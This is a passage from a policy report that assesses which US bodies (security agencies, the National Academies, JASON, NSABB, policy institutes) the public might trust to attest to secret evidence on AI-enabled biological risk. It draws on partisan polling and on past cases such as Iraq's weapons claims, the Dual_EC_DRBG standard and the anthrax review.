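Both testing institutes now describe much of their work as security, and both have links to intelligence agencies. In the United States, this should increase trust in the institutes among Republicans, who trust the FBI, the NSA, Homeland Security and the Defense Department more than they trust the CDC. It could reduce trust among Democrats and independents, who trust the CDC more. Two older disputes, over Iraq's weapons and a NIST encryption standard, also give people in any party reason to be wary when a security agency vouches for secret evidence.

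### Who trusts the security agencies

YouGov's *Trust in Government Agencies* (2026) asked 1,063 American citizens in February 2026 to rate the trustworthiness of 25 federal agencies on the same scale. The table shows the share who called each agency trustworthy or very trustworthy.

| Agency | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDC | 51% | 30% | 33% | Democrats ahead by 18 |
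| NIH | 36% | 30% | 32% | Democrats ahead by 4 |
| CIA | 17% | 20% | 41% | Republicans ahead by 24 |
| FBI | 23% | 24% | 52% | Republicans ahead by 29 |
| NSA | 20% | 19% | 51% | Republicans ahead by 31 |
| Defense Department | 16% | 27% | 62% | Republicans ahead by 46 |
| Homeland Security | 12% | 26% | 60% | Republicans ahead by 48 |

Only about 285 Republicans and 350 Democrats took part, so a gap under roughly nine points could be chance. The other gaps are too large for that. About a third of Republicans trust each health agency, while less than a quarter of Democrats trust each security agency in the table. An attester from the security agencies would therefore start out more trusted in one party and less trusted in the other.

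The total number of people who believe a warning about AI biorisk might hardly change if it came from a security agency instead of a health agency. Atske reports that in Pew's autumn 2026 survey, 48% of adults had a favorable opinion of the FBI, 47% of the CDC and 43% of Homeland Security.

These ratings also reflect work unrelated to biology. Gallup's *Americans' Job Ratings of Six Key U.S. Agencies Worsen* (2025) reports a partisan gap of 59 points for Homeland Security and 48 for Defense, and connects Republicans' high ratings to the administration's use of both departments against illegal immigration and crime. A Democrat who dislikes immigration raids might still believe a Homeland Security laboratory about a virus. Opinions of the NSA are probably less firmly held, since 42% of YouGov's respondents chose the neutral answer or had no opinion.

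The public rates the uniformed military more highly than the department that runs it. In June 2026, 61% of adults had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in the military (Gallup, 2026). *U.S. Cabinet Department Job Ratings Worse This Year* (Jones, 2026) reports that ratings of the Defense Department fell to a new low that autumn. Confidence in the military also differs by party. Among Republicans it was 88% in Gallup's 2025 poll, up 18 points in a year (Deseret News, 2025), and more Republicans than Democrats expressed confidence in a later poll by YouGov (2025). Still, people who distrust the defense secretary might believe a military doctor or an officer from an army laboratory.

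Few pollsters ask whether people believe what agencies tell them. AP-NORC (2026), a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, asked, but only about federal agencies in general. Between 2024 and summer 2026, the share with at least moderate trust in the agencies' information rose from 26% to 49% among Republicans and fell from 72% to 41% among Democrats. Claims about foreign weapons programmes may face extra doubt, since Fortune's *Six in 10 Americans don't trust what the federal government tells them* (2026) reports that majorities in the same poll had little or no trust in federal information about foreign affairs.

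### How the FBI changed sides

Before 2016, Republicans and Democrats had similar views of the FBI. Republicans began to turn against it in 2017, when it was investigating links between Trump's campaign and Russia and Trump fired its director, James Comey. Their opinion had recovered by September 2019, when majorities of both parties viewed the bureau favorably in a Pew survey reported by beSpacific.

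The recovery didn't last. In August 2022, with Joe Biden in office, FBI agents searched Trump's Florida home for classified documents. By September 2023, Gallup found Democrats 44 points more positive than Republicans about the FBI's work, the same gap as for the CDC. Trump then returned to office and put Kash Patel in charge of the FBI. In September 2025, Republicans were 28 points more positive than Democrats.

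The size of the reversal depends on the question. In Pew's August 2025 figures, 54% of Republicans and 45% of Democrats had a favorable opinion of the FBI, a nine-point gap (Hiester, *Republicans’ views of DOJ, FBI improve, Democrats’ worsen*). In an April 2026 poll of 1,516 registered voters, the gap was 34 points for the FBI and 27 for the CIA, with Republicans ahead on both. *MAGA loves the deep state now* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026) contrasts these gaps with a 50-point Democratic lead on the FBI in a 2022 Gallup poll. But *Public warms to FBI, CIA, remains cool to other agencies, Gallup says*, a Federal Times article that appears to cover the same Gallup poll, calls the CDC's 41-point gap the widest, so the 50-point figure may be wrong.

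The share of adults who rated the CIA's work excellent or good fell from 60% in 2019 to 40% in 2024 (Gallup, 2024) and about 30% a year later. Even after Trump's return, Republicans in YouGov's poll trusted the CIA less than any other security agency in the table.

Trust in the security agencies has followed the presidency more closely than trust in the CDC has. Between September 2023 and September 2025, the partisan gap in Gallup's polling moved by 72 points for the FBI and by about 39 for the CDC. Pew Research Center's *Republicans' Views of Justice Department, FBI Rebound* (2025) shows a similar difference over a single year. The gap on Homeland Security swung by 58 points, from a Democratic lead of 16 to a Republican lead of 42, while the Democratic lead on the CDC shrank by 16 points. The largest changes in trust in the CDC came with the pandemic and the new vaccine policies.

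Republicans' opinion of federal agencies has not fully recovered under a Republican president. Of the agencies Gallup asked about in both 2019 and 2025, Homeland Security was the only one that Republicans rated higher in 2025.

### Iraq's biological weapons

A famous failure of secret evidence partly concerned biological weapons. In October 2002, US intelligence agencies stated with high confidence, in a joint assessment for the president and Congress, that Iraq had biological weapons. They judged most parts of its biological programme to be larger and more advanced than before the 1991 Gulf War. On 5 February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council that Iraq had mobile factories for making biological agents. He assured the council that "every statement I make today is backed up by sources, solid sources".

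Powell cited four sources for the factories. The main one was an Iraqi engineer, codenamed Curveball, who had sought asylum in Germany. German intelligence officers passed on what he told them but would not let the CIA question him. The Defense Intelligence Agency had already identified another of the four as a fabricator, but nobody withdrew his reports. In 2005, a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb concluded that Curveball had supplied virtually all the information about the factories and had made it up.

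Secrecy also hid disagreement. The government published a short version of the October assessment, and the Senate Intelligence Committee later found that officials had removed many of the original's caveats. For example, Air Force intelligence doubted that Iraq was building small drones mainly to spread chemical or biological agents. The Air Force knew more about drones than most of the agencies that disagreed with it, but the public version left out its objection. Members of Congress could have read the full assessment before voting to authorize war, but according to later press reports, only a handful of senators did.

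UN inspectors searched Iraq for almost four months before the invasion and found no evidence that it had restarted its banned programmes. After the invasion, the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency announced that two captured trailers were biological factories. The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led search team, concluded that the trailers were almost certainly for making hydrogen, probably for weather balloons. Its 2004 report found that Iraq had probably destroyed its biological weapons in the early 1990s and had abandoned the programme by about 1996.

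Silberman and Robb found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' conclusions, although they had no authority to examine how politicians used those conclusions. If Silberman and Robb were right, the analysts were honest but badly mistaken, which Mayer and colleagues would class as a failure of ability more than integrity. The officials who cut the caveats are harder to defend. In Britain, the government published its own dossier in September 2002, and the Chilcot inquiry concluded in 2016 that ministers had presented the threat with unjustified certainty.

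American polls show little sign of lasting damage to the CIA from Iraq. Gallup first asked about the agency's performance in September 2003, when 45% of adults rated it positively. The figure was 47% in 2009 and 60% in 2019. Gallup has no earlier figure, so these polls would not show a fall in the summer of 2003. Many Republicans also continued to believe that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction, so some people may never have considered Iraq a failure by the agencies. In a 2005 experiment by the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler, conservatives who read a correction became more likely to believe that Iraq had possessed the weapons. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter later obtained the same result from a much larger sample, but it disappeared when they simplified the question.

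The damage was clearer in Britain. In August 2013, the government asked the House of Commons to support military action over a chemical attack in Syria, and published an intelligence assessment that blamed the Syrian regime. David Cameron, the prime minister, told members that Iraq had "well and truly poisoned" public opinion. The Commons voted against action by 285 to 272. UN inspectors soon confirmed that sarin, a nerve agent, had been used. Iraq plainly made it harder to persuade people of a well-founded claim, although the vote reflected more than disbelief, since many members opposed a new war whatever the evidence.

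Intelligence agencies can also regain credibility. In the winter of 2021–22, American and British officials warned publicly that Russia was about to invade Ukraine. French and German officials doubted it until the invasion in February proved the warnings right. A claim that an AI model could help someone build a biological weapon has no date by which it can be checked. If no attack follows, the claim may have been wrong, or the warning may have led companies to add better safeguards.

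### The NSA and a NIST standard

In the Dual_EC_DRBG affair, critics suspected the NSA of weakening a NIST standard on purpose. NIST writes the encryption standards that the US government uses and much of the world copies. Encryption depends on random numbers that nobody else can predict. In 2006, NIST approved four methods of generating them, including Dual_EC_DRBG, which the NSA had designed.

The method uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a type of curve whose points can be added together and multiplied by whole numbers. The computer holds a secret number, *s*. At each step it does two things:

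output = most of the digits of the *x*-coordinate of *s*Q

next secret number = the *x*-coordinate of *s*P

An eavesdropper who sees the output can find *s*Q by trying about 65,000 possibilities for the missing digits. *s*Q alone should be useless, because nobody knows a practical way to get from it to *s*P. But if whoever chose the points knows a number *d* for which P = *d*Q, they can multiply *s*Q by *d* to get *s*P. That gives them the next secret number and all the later outputs, so they could read messages that everyone else thought were safe.

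Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed this out at a conference in August 2007, without accusing anyone of knowing *d*. NIST kept the method in its standard for six more years. In September 2013, newspapers published material from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, about a secret NSA effort to weaken commercial encryption, and The New York Times linked that effort to this standard. In December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make the method the default in one of its products. RSA denied that it had knowingly weakened anything. Nobody has publicly proved that the NSA had *d*, but Michael Wertheimer, the agency's former research director, later said it was regrettable that the agency kept supporting the method after 2007.

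Within days of the story breaking, NIST advised people to stop using the method, reopened the standard for public comment and said it would never deliberately weaken a standard. It then asked a panel of outside experts, including the cryptographer Ron Rivest, to review what had gone wrong. In 2014 the panel advised NIST to hire more cryptographers of its own, so that it could judge the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. NIST removed the method in 2015 and published new rules for developing standards in 2016.

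NIST also changed how it worked, holding an open contest to choose encryption that could resist quantum computers. Starting in 2016, researchers from many countries submitted designs and attacked each other's. The first standards came out in 2024, and many of their designers were European. NIST seems to have regained much of its standing with experts, since so many took part. Some doubts remained, and in 2022 the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein sued for records of the NSA's influence on the contest. The general public seems to have hardly noticed any of this.

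The US testing centre is part of NIST and coordinates with the NSA, as the NIST cryptographers did. Its leaders could take the 2014 panel's main recommendation as a warning. Without its own biologists, the centre can't tell whether another agency's advice on a biology test is sound, and it may struggle to hire many on its small budget.

Secrecy makes the centre's position harder. Shumow and Ferguson could find the weakness because NIST published the whole method, including P and Q. Outsiders could not examine a secret biological test in the same way. The centre could still publish its general methods, label any part the NSA contributed, and let a few outside specialists see the rest. NIST's request for comments on its draft guidance for uplift tests follows the practice it adopted after 2013, but guidance on methods does not let anyone check a particular result.

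### What each kind of agency knows and wants

Security agencies have better access to secret intelligence on who wants biological weapons, and they have the clearances and secure buildings to handle dangerous test results. Some health officials have clearances too, but the CDC was not on the original member list of the centre's taskforce.

Health agencies generally know more biology than security agencies. The CDC runs laboratories for the most dangerous viruses and helps regulate which other laboratories may hold them, while NIH funds and employs thousands of biologists. Security agencies' expertise is more uneven. The army has a leading infectious disease laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, and the FBI investigated the 2001 anthrax letters, but the NSA specializes in communications and codes. After the intelligence failure on Iraq's weapons, Silberman and Robb recommended that the intelligence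 agencies set up an advisory group of biologists. Neither kind of agency has obvious expertise in AI models, which is one reason to have a testing centre.

The two kinds of agency also differ in what they usually publish. The CDC has issued a weekly report on disease and death for decades, and state health departments and university researchers can compare much of it with their own data. An intelligence agency normally gives a conclusion and a level of confidence, as the CIA did on the origin of COVID-19, but withholds the evidence. Withholding evidence protects sources and is appropriate for biological test results that could help an attacker, but it has given people little chance to learn how often the agency is right.

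Their motives may lead listeners to expect different errors. A security agency can gain money and powers from a threat, so people who remember Iraq may expect it to exaggerate. They would then find its reassurance more convincing than its warnings. But security agencies also want to use advanced AI, and the NSA might prefer to keep quiet about a capability it finds useful. Dual_EC_DRBG makes that suspicion more plausible, since the NSA's job of breaking foreign codes conflicted with its job of protecting American ones. A listener with this in mind would find the NSA's reassurance weak and its public warning persuasive.

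The CDC has no comparable use for a dangerous AI model, and its mission gives it reason to prevent epidemics. NIH is less detached because it funds research that a warning might lead to restrictions on. Both agencies also answer to political appointees, so someone who distrusts the administration would have the same worry about them as about the CIA.

### Gains and losses from calling it security

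Supporters of a security framing can point out that it reaches people who no longer trust health agencies. In YouGov's poll, 62% of Republicans trusted the Defense Department and 33% trusted the CDC. Concern about hostile states is also widespread. Vigers and Lall report in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* that 87% of Americans think foreign governments are at least somewhat likely to use AI to attack the United States within 20 years. The AI Policy Institute's polls also offer tentative evidence that Republicans viewed the US testing centre more favourably after it dropped "safety" from its name.

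A biological threat is a threat to security as well as health, so the security framing is honest. It may even be necessary, because companies and intelligence agencies will not share their most sensitive information with a body that cannot protect it. Because Republicans control the White House, a tester that only Democrats believed would also have little influence on policy in 2026.

Critics can reply that the framing exchanges one partisan audience for another. According to Vigers and Lall, Democrats are more likely than Republicans to expect AI to make national security risks worse, so many of them might accept a warning about AI and biology from a source they trust, but only 20% of them trust the NSA. Security agencies would not be more persuasive to independents either, since independents trust every security agency in YouGov's table less than they trust the CDC or NIH.

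People who care about civil liberties are a separate audience that includes both Republicans and Democrats. In March 2013, James Clapper, then the Director of National Intelligence, told a Senate committee that the NSA did not knowingly collect data on millions of Americans. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden soon showed that it was collecting their phone records in bulk, and Clapper apologized for his answer. That July, 94 Republicans and 111 Democrats in the House of Representatives voted for a proposal to end the collection, just short of a majority. This audience may fear that a biological threat will become a reason to monitor what everyone asks a chatbot.

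The Republican gains may not last either. Chalfant reports falling Republican support for Cabinet departments in 2026, and the FBI's history suggests a Democratic president could reverse the partisan gap within a year or two. A model that anyone can download may stay in circulation longer than that. Republicans who believed the NSA's reassurance about the model under Trump might want a new test under his successor, and Democrats might want one while Trump is still in office.

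Foreign audiences have no reason to follow American party loyalties, but they remember Edward Snowden's leaks about the NSA. In 2017, Reuters reported that experts from allied countries, including Germany, Japan and Israel, were resisting two NSA encryption methods, Simon and Speck, at the International Organization for Standardization. Some said they did not trust the NSA's motives and cited Dual_EC_DRBG, an earlier NSA-backed random number generator suspected of containing a backdoor. The organization rejected Simon and Speck the next year, although nobody had found a hidden weakness in them.

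An AI test would face a similar problem in Brussels or New Delhi. European regulators may suspect American security officials of protecting American companies or of wanting to exaggerate the danger of a Chinese model. They would have more reason to believe a warning about an American model.

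## The National Academies, JASON and federal advisory boards

An agency that people distrust can ask outside scientists to check its evidence. In the United States, the usual candidates are the National Academies, the JASON group and the advisory boards that federal departments appoint. Supporters describe these bodies as above party politics. The bodies have sometimes given agencies unwelcome advice, but they depend heavily on federal money. In 2026 the president threatened to cut off the Academies' federal funding.

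### How each body works

Congress chartered the National Academy of Sciences in 1863 to advise the government. It and the academies for engineering and medicine now run hundreds of committees through their operating arm, the National Research Council. A federal agency usually commissions and pays for a study, sometimes on Congress's orders, though private donors and the Academies pay for some. The sponsor and the Academies agree on the question the committee will answer.

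The Federal Advisory Committee Act limits the sponsor's influence. An agency can't use a committee's advice if the government managed or controlled the committee. The Academies have to announce the proposed members, invite public comments on them, and disclose any conflict of interest they consider unavoidable. Outside experts review the draft, and the committee doesn't learn their names until publication. The Academies must then publish the report, or a shortened version if the full text would reveal secrets. Some committees include people with security clearances, but most work from public sources, so they can't vouch for withheld evidence.

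JASON is smaller and far more secretive. Its members, mostly university professors, choose new members themselves and often stay anonymous. Agencies pay for studies through a contract with the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government. HigherGov's *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete* reports that the Pentagon put the membership at about 70 in May 2026. According to Govly's *JASON Advisory Group Program Management, Logistics, and Security Support Services* (2026), the Pentagon wanted the group's manager to maintain a secure facility, follow conflict-of-interest rules and handle clearances at the highest levels. JASON can therefore see evidence that most Academies committees cannot, but the sponsoring agency has a large say in whether anyone else reads the study.

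Federal advisory boards are closer to the government. A department writes the charter, chooses the members and supplies the staff, although the law requires a balanced membership and mostly open meetings. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) advises on biological research that people could misuse. The health secretary appoints its voting members, who must follow federal ethics rules. NIH runs the board's office, and in July 2014 it dismissed 11 of the board's longest-serving members by email. The board's advice on a disputed study goes to the NIH director and the health secretary, who consult the rest of the government before deciding, as NSABB (2012) describes for the cases below. Someone who distrusts the health secretary therefore has a reason to distrust the board.

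### The FBI's anthrax evidence

In 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to journalists and senators, and five people died. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an army researcher at Fort Detrick, had acted alone. He died by suicide in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. That year the FBI commissioned the National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011).

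The most important scientific evidence came from unusual mutations in a few of the spores in the letters. Investigators tested more than 1,000 laboratory samples of the same strain for four of these mutations and found all four in only eight, which they traced to a flask that Ivins controlled. The committee agreed that this was consistent with the FBI's account but did not think it proved that the spores came from the flask. The same mutations could have arisen separately in another culture, and the FBI had not fully explored that possibility.

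The committee agreed with the FBI on some points, including that the bureau had identified the strain correctly, according to the National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011). But it disputed the claim that only Ivins had the specialized knowledge to prepare the spores, according to KUNC's *FBI Faulted for Overstating Science in Anthrax Case* (2011). The committee's chair, Alice Gast, called the scientific evidence "consistent with their conclusions but not as definitive as stated" (Associated Press, 2011).

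The committee did not judge whether Ivins was guilty, because the FBI hadn't asked it to. The Justice Department replied that science alone rarely solves a case and that investigators had relied on all their evidence together. Both sides could be right, because the committee reduced the weight of only one piece of evidence.

A committee that contradicts its sponsor goes against its perceived bias, so the finding deserves extra weight. But it had little practical effect, because the Justice Department had closed the case a year earlier. The FBI also influenced the review's timing and scope. After seeing a draft in autumn 2010, it supplied hundreds of pages of new documents, which delayed publication. The committee worked without classified material and recommended that someone review that material.

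A similar committee could examine whether an AI company's tests support what the company says about a model, without having to decide how dangerous the model is. The company could limit the review by choosing the question and the records, as the FBI did. Readers would need to know what the committee asked for but did not receive.

### Two bird flu papers

The NSABB's decisions on bird flu are a closer parallel to disputes about AI biorisk, because the research findings might have helped an attacker. In 2011, two NIH-funded teams altered the H5N1 virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison submitted his paper to *Nature*, and Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam submitted his to *Science*.

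That December, the board recommended that the journals remove the details needed to repeat the work. After hearing from experts, it had judged that the possible harm outweighed the benefits, according to the abstract of *The NSABB Recommendations*. Selected scientists would still have received the full text (National Geographic's *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance*), but everyone else would have had to trust the board's judgment that the removed details were dangerous.

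In March 2012 the board reversed itself. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and a 12-to-6 vote to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further revision. NIH says the board had considered clearer manuscripts, the views of additional flu experts, unpublished epidemiological data and security information. Fouchier's revision made clear that ferrets that caught his virus through the air had not died of it, contrary to what many had assumed. Officials had also found no workable way to send the removed details only to selected scientists.

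In a letter that soon leaked, board member Michael Osterholm complained that officials had designed the meeting to produce the result they got. NIH defended the way it had run the meeting. As CIDRAP News' *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* (2012) notes, NIH had funded both studies, so it had an interest in seeing them published. People who trusted the board could take the reversal as a sign of honesty, since the members had to admit that their first advice no longer held, while people who distrusted NIH could take it as a sign of pressure. Outsiders couldn't settle the matter by reading the new evidence because part of it was secret.

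The published vote was useful because it showed that a third of the members still objected to the plan for Fouchier's paper. The Iraq assessment might have done less damage if the public had seen its dissents as clearly. But the 18 members read the same manuscripts and heard the same briefings, so their votes were not 18 independent judgments.

Both papers came out within three months of the vote, and no known outbreak has resulted from them. This doesn't show that the second decision was right, because even a serious risk may never lead to a disaster.

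Researchers have since made restricted publication work, roughly in the form the NSABB wanted in 2011. In October 2025, a team led by Microsoft scientists reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that DNA suppliers' screening software missed many of them. The team gave its most sensitive data to a non-profit organization that checks who is asking before granting access.

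### The Academies' report on AI and biology

In October 2023, President Biden ordered a study of how AI could increase or reduce biological risks. The National Academies published the resulting report, *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, on 14 March 2025, after President Trump had revoked the order. The Defense Department, the Army Research Office and the National Academy of Sciences funded the report.

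The National Academies describe the committee's task as covering AI-enabled biological design tools and the data used to train them, particularly where they might contribute to an epidemic or pandemic. Design tools propose new proteins, genes or genomes, and people usually need some training to use them. The committee was not asked to measure how much a chatbot helps a novice, so citing its report as evidence about ChatGPT or Claude goes beyond the report's scope. The members relied mainly on published research, so they were reviewers of public evidence rather than attesters in the strict sense, but other scientists can check their findings.

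The committee found that the tools available at the time could design fairly simple things, such as toxins and other single molecules, but that none could design a new virus from scratch, and that the data to train such a tool did not exist. Someone would still have to make and test any design in a laboratory. The committee also saw benefits for biosecurity, such as faster development of vaccines and treatments. A member who wrote about the report for The Connected Ideas Project called the truth "neither so dire nor so utopian" as the public debate suggested.

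The finding about viruses was out of date within six months. In September 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute announced that they had used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They built and tested about 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses. These viruses are harmless to people and have very small genomes, and the researchers had excluded viruses that infect humans from the model's training data. A speaker can no longer cite the Academies for the claim that AI cannot design any virus, although the result doesn't show that AI can design one that infects people.

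The point about laboratory work has held up better. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*, updated in September 2026, still makes it. The eight-week trial by Hong and colleagues gives it some support, though the trial used models from mid-2025. But Anthropic has since withdrawn its assurance that its models fall well short of helping a sophisticated user, and such a user may already have the laboratory skills that novices lack.

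The committee expected its findings to become outdated, and recommended an "if-then" approach, in which the government decides beforehand how it would respond to particular advances, such as a new data set on what makes viruses dangerous, and then watches for them. *AI-Enabled Biological Design and the Risks of Synthetic Biology* (2026), one of a series of blog posts about the report, notes how much had happened in the field in the two months since the previous post.

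The report came out more than 16 months after Biden's order. That pace suited the anthrax review, because the evidence in a closed case doesn't change. AI companies release new models every few months, so an Academies committee might be more useful for judging how testers measure biological risk than for judging what the latest model can do.

The committee's membership could also cause arguments. One member, Patrick Boyle, came from the biotechnology company Ginkgo and advised a small venture capital firm that invests in biotechnology, according to the National Academies' biographies. He had also served on two earlier Academies studies of biosecurity and the biological economy, which is presumably why the Academies wanted him. Readers can take his disclosed interests into account, but a sceptic may still consider them disqualifying.

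### The Pentagon drops JASON

In 1997, JASON studied how genetic engineering might produce new biological weapons. The biophysicist Steven Block, who led the study, later published an unclassified account.

The Defense Department let JASON's contract lapse in spring 2019, saying that its needs had changed. The public found out at a congressional hearing on 9 April, when Jim Cooper, a Democratic congressman, asked a nuclear weapons official whether she knew that the Pentagon had "summarily terminated" the contract (Aftergood, *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel*, 2019). Her agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration, kept JASON going with a temporary contract, according to Physics World's *Last-minute intervention saves JASON government advisory panel from closure* (2019). In June the agency agreed to pay $5 million for three studies over eight months, including a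 classified study of how plutonium ages inside nuclear weapons (ExchangeMonitor, *NNSA Awards MITRE Corp. $5M Contract for JASON Studies*, 2019). It later extended the arrangement for up to a year, Defense Daily's *NNSA Extends JASONs Contract for One Year* reports.

Republicans and Democrats in both houses of Congress had objected to the cancellation. In a 3 May letter, they warned that it could deprive national security agencies of "sober and sound advice", according to the Federation of American Scientists. That December, Congress directed the Pentagon to make a new arrangement with JASON, under a different office from the one that had let the contract lapse. Congress' *Advisory Role of JASON Scientific Advisory Group* (2019) directs the defense secretary to seek JASON's advice on subjects including "existential and technologically-amplified threats". A biological weapon made with an AI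 model's help would fit that description.

JASON returned to a Pentagon contract, which was due to expire on 27 August 2026. In a notice that May, the department asked for organizations able to manage the group afterwards, so it evidently meant to keep JASON going. It planned to consider only research centres attached to universities or the government, because it wanted unbiased work. JASON has survived an attempt to end its funding, but a single office could endanger it without public debate.

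Secrecy makes JASON a poor choice for persuading the public. The group completed at least seven studies in one year, including "Domestic Nuclear Surge Operations", and FAS had to ask the government to review them for release. Someone who hears that JASON has confirmed a danger may be unable to read the study or find out who wrote it. Legislators with access to the classified version can judge it for themselves, and the 2019 letter suggests that members of both parties would take it seriously. Voters who relied on those legislators would still have to trust both them and JASON without seeing the evidence.

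### The Academies lose money and political support

The National Academies were already running deficits before Trump returned to office, with shortfalls of $63 million in 2022 and $40 million in 2023, according to Wadman (2025), in *National Academies, staggering from Trump cuts, on brink of dramatic downsizing*. In 2025 the National Research Council lost more than 50 federal contracts and cut its staff from 1,200 to 1,000. Its spending fell from $205 million to $189 million, and spending on its own direct work, such as committee meetings and staff pay, fell by 14%. Zhang (2026), in *Report Shows National Academies Spending Drop as Trump Threatens Funding*, also reports that the year still ended with a $3.6 million surplus, thanks partly to higher membership dues and more donations.

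The political threat grew out of a dispute about climate change. The Academies help write a manual on scientific evidence for federal judges, and its latest edition had a chapter on climate science. In January 2026, 27 Republican state attorneys general objected to the chapter. The judiciary's research centre removed it from the online manual, but the Academies kept it on their own site. In May, 11 Republican members of Congress wrote to the White House asking it to consider suspending or debarring the Academies, which would make them ineligible for new federal grants and contracts. The health department had imposed the same penalty on EcoHealth. *Republican Lawmakers Suggest Cutting Off Funding for National Academies* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Russ Vought, the president's budget director, replied "On it" to a post about the letter.

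On 19 July, Trump ordered officials to consider it. He had written that taxpayers "should not be funding Climate Fraud" (Clark, 2026, *Trump threatens National Academies over climate work*). Three days earlier, the Academies had published a report on how far scientists can link particular storms and heatwaves to climate change.

Legal Planet's *Escalating the War on Science* (2026) points out that the government has to complete several procedural steps before it can debar anyone. The dispute was still open at the end of September. In Federal News Network's *A dispute involving the National Academies continues to test the suspension* (2026), the lawyer David Robbins said that things get complicated when a president appears to have already reached a conclusion.

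Losing federal money would hurt the Academies severely, though estimates of its share of their funding differ. Legal Planet puts federal grants and contracts at about 70% of their funding, while Zhang puts federal money at nearly half of their 2024 revenue. Zhang's figure may be lower because its revenue total includes investment income and gifts that Legal Planet leaves out.

The critics say that the climate chapter's reviewers included nobody with a dissenting view, and that its authors and funders had conflicts of interest. House Republicans made similar complaints about the committee on extreme weather, two of whose members had helped with climate courses for judges. In January 2025, the Academies removed another member of that committee, who worked on climate litigation for a campaign group, on the same day that an oil industry blog criticized her. Legal Planet replies that reviewers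 have to know the subject and that people who deny climate science don't qualify. That is a fair reason to leave them out of peer review, but it doesn't answer the charge that some experts had taken a side in court cases.

Pressure can also affect who is willing to serve. Zhang (2026), in *Trump Proposes Defunding National Academies*, reports that one member of the extreme weather committee resigned because she feared that conservative groups and the administration would target the panel. Randy Schekman, who chairs another Academies study, said the leadership had tried to keep a low profile to avoid antagonizing the administration. A committee on AI and biology might lose members in the same way if its subject became partisan, and readers would not know who had declined to join.

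Private money would not necessarily protect the Academies. In 2025 they used it for a fast review of the evidence that greenhouse gases endanger the public, while the administration was preparing to abandon that finding. James Comer, who chairs the House oversight committee, called the review a "blatant partisan act" and gave the use of donors' money as one reason. A committee that chooses its own questions can take up unwelcome ones that an agency might never commission, but it can also look like a campaigner.

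### Are these bodies above party?

Even the Academies' critics sometimes treat them as an authority. When House Republicans demanded documents in July, they argued that oversight mattered because the Academies were "one of the most trusted and respected providers" of science to federal agencies. In January 2026, a Republican-controlled Congress ordered NASA to commission an Academies study of cuts at one of its main research centres (National Academies' *Assessment of the Technical and Scientific Capabilities at NASA Goddard* (2026)). JASON also had bipartisan support in 2019. But all of this is evidence about politicians and officials, who have used these bodies for decades, rather than about the public.

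No pollster appears to have published trust in the Academies by party, and nobody seems to have polled the public about JASON or the NSABB. When Annenberg asked about a disagreement over climate change, more adults sided with the National Academy of Sciences than with the Environmental Protection Agency, but most chose neither or weren't sure. Many of them had probably never heard of the Academy. The closest figures by party are Pew's on trust in scientists in general, for which Kennedy and Kikuchi report a 25-point gap between the parties. Members of an Academies advisory council have written that the public doubts whether scientists can overcome their biases, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Confidence in Science Remains High, but Public Questions Adherence to Science's Norms*.

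Most voters have no reason to dislike a body they have never heard of, but the first thing they learn about it may come from a critic. Trump's post could lower Republicans' trust in the Academies, as the Biden endorsement did for *Nature*, even though the Academies endorsed nobody. If a committee then warned about an AI model, critics could bring up the climate dispute before most people had read anything about the biology. Small mistakes would also help critics. In November 2026, the Academies delayed a report on keeping the scientific record reliable because some of its citations gave authors the wrong first names. The errors didn't affect the findings, as the National Academies' *Statement on Publication of New Report* (2026) explains, but they would be easy to mock.

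The Academies' dependence on federal money gives Democrats a different reason to doubt them. If the Academies said that a model the administration favored was safe, a Democrat might suspect them of protecting their contracts. A Republican who thinks the Academies care mainly about opposing Trump would be more suspicious if they warned that the model was dangerous.

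## Independent panels and multinational reports

Most policy institutes and international panels could survive without the federal money that the National Academies depend on. But they have their own funders and critics, and few of them see withheld evidence, so their publications on AI and biology mostly review other people's findings. Some cryptographers had a better chance to vouch for unpublished evidence in November 2026, when Anthropic showed them a new attack on encryption before publishing it.

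### Policy institutes

The RAND Corporation depends on federal money and has run research centres for the US military for decades. Many of its staff have security clearances, so they can see more secrets than staff at most institutes. Its published work on AI and biology has been both reassuring and alarming. For a study released in January 2024, small teams planned a biological attack, some with a chatbot and the internet and others with the internet alone. Experts who scored the plans found no significant difference between the two groups. In 2025, Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey argued in another RAND paper that companies' safety assessments relied too heavily on the idea that making a virus takes hands-on skill. They judged the instructions given by three chatbots from 2024 and found that the chatbots could accurately guide a user through making live poliovirus from synthetic DNA, but no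 novice tried to follow the instructions in a laboratory.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security gets much of its money from private grants and works mostly from public evidence. In 2025, its researchers proposed that evaluations of biological AI models focus on abilities that could help start a pandemic, such as making a virus spread more easily. Its director, Inglesby, was an early critic of the bird flu experiments and later advised Biden's White House on COVID-19, a record that could attract or put off either party.

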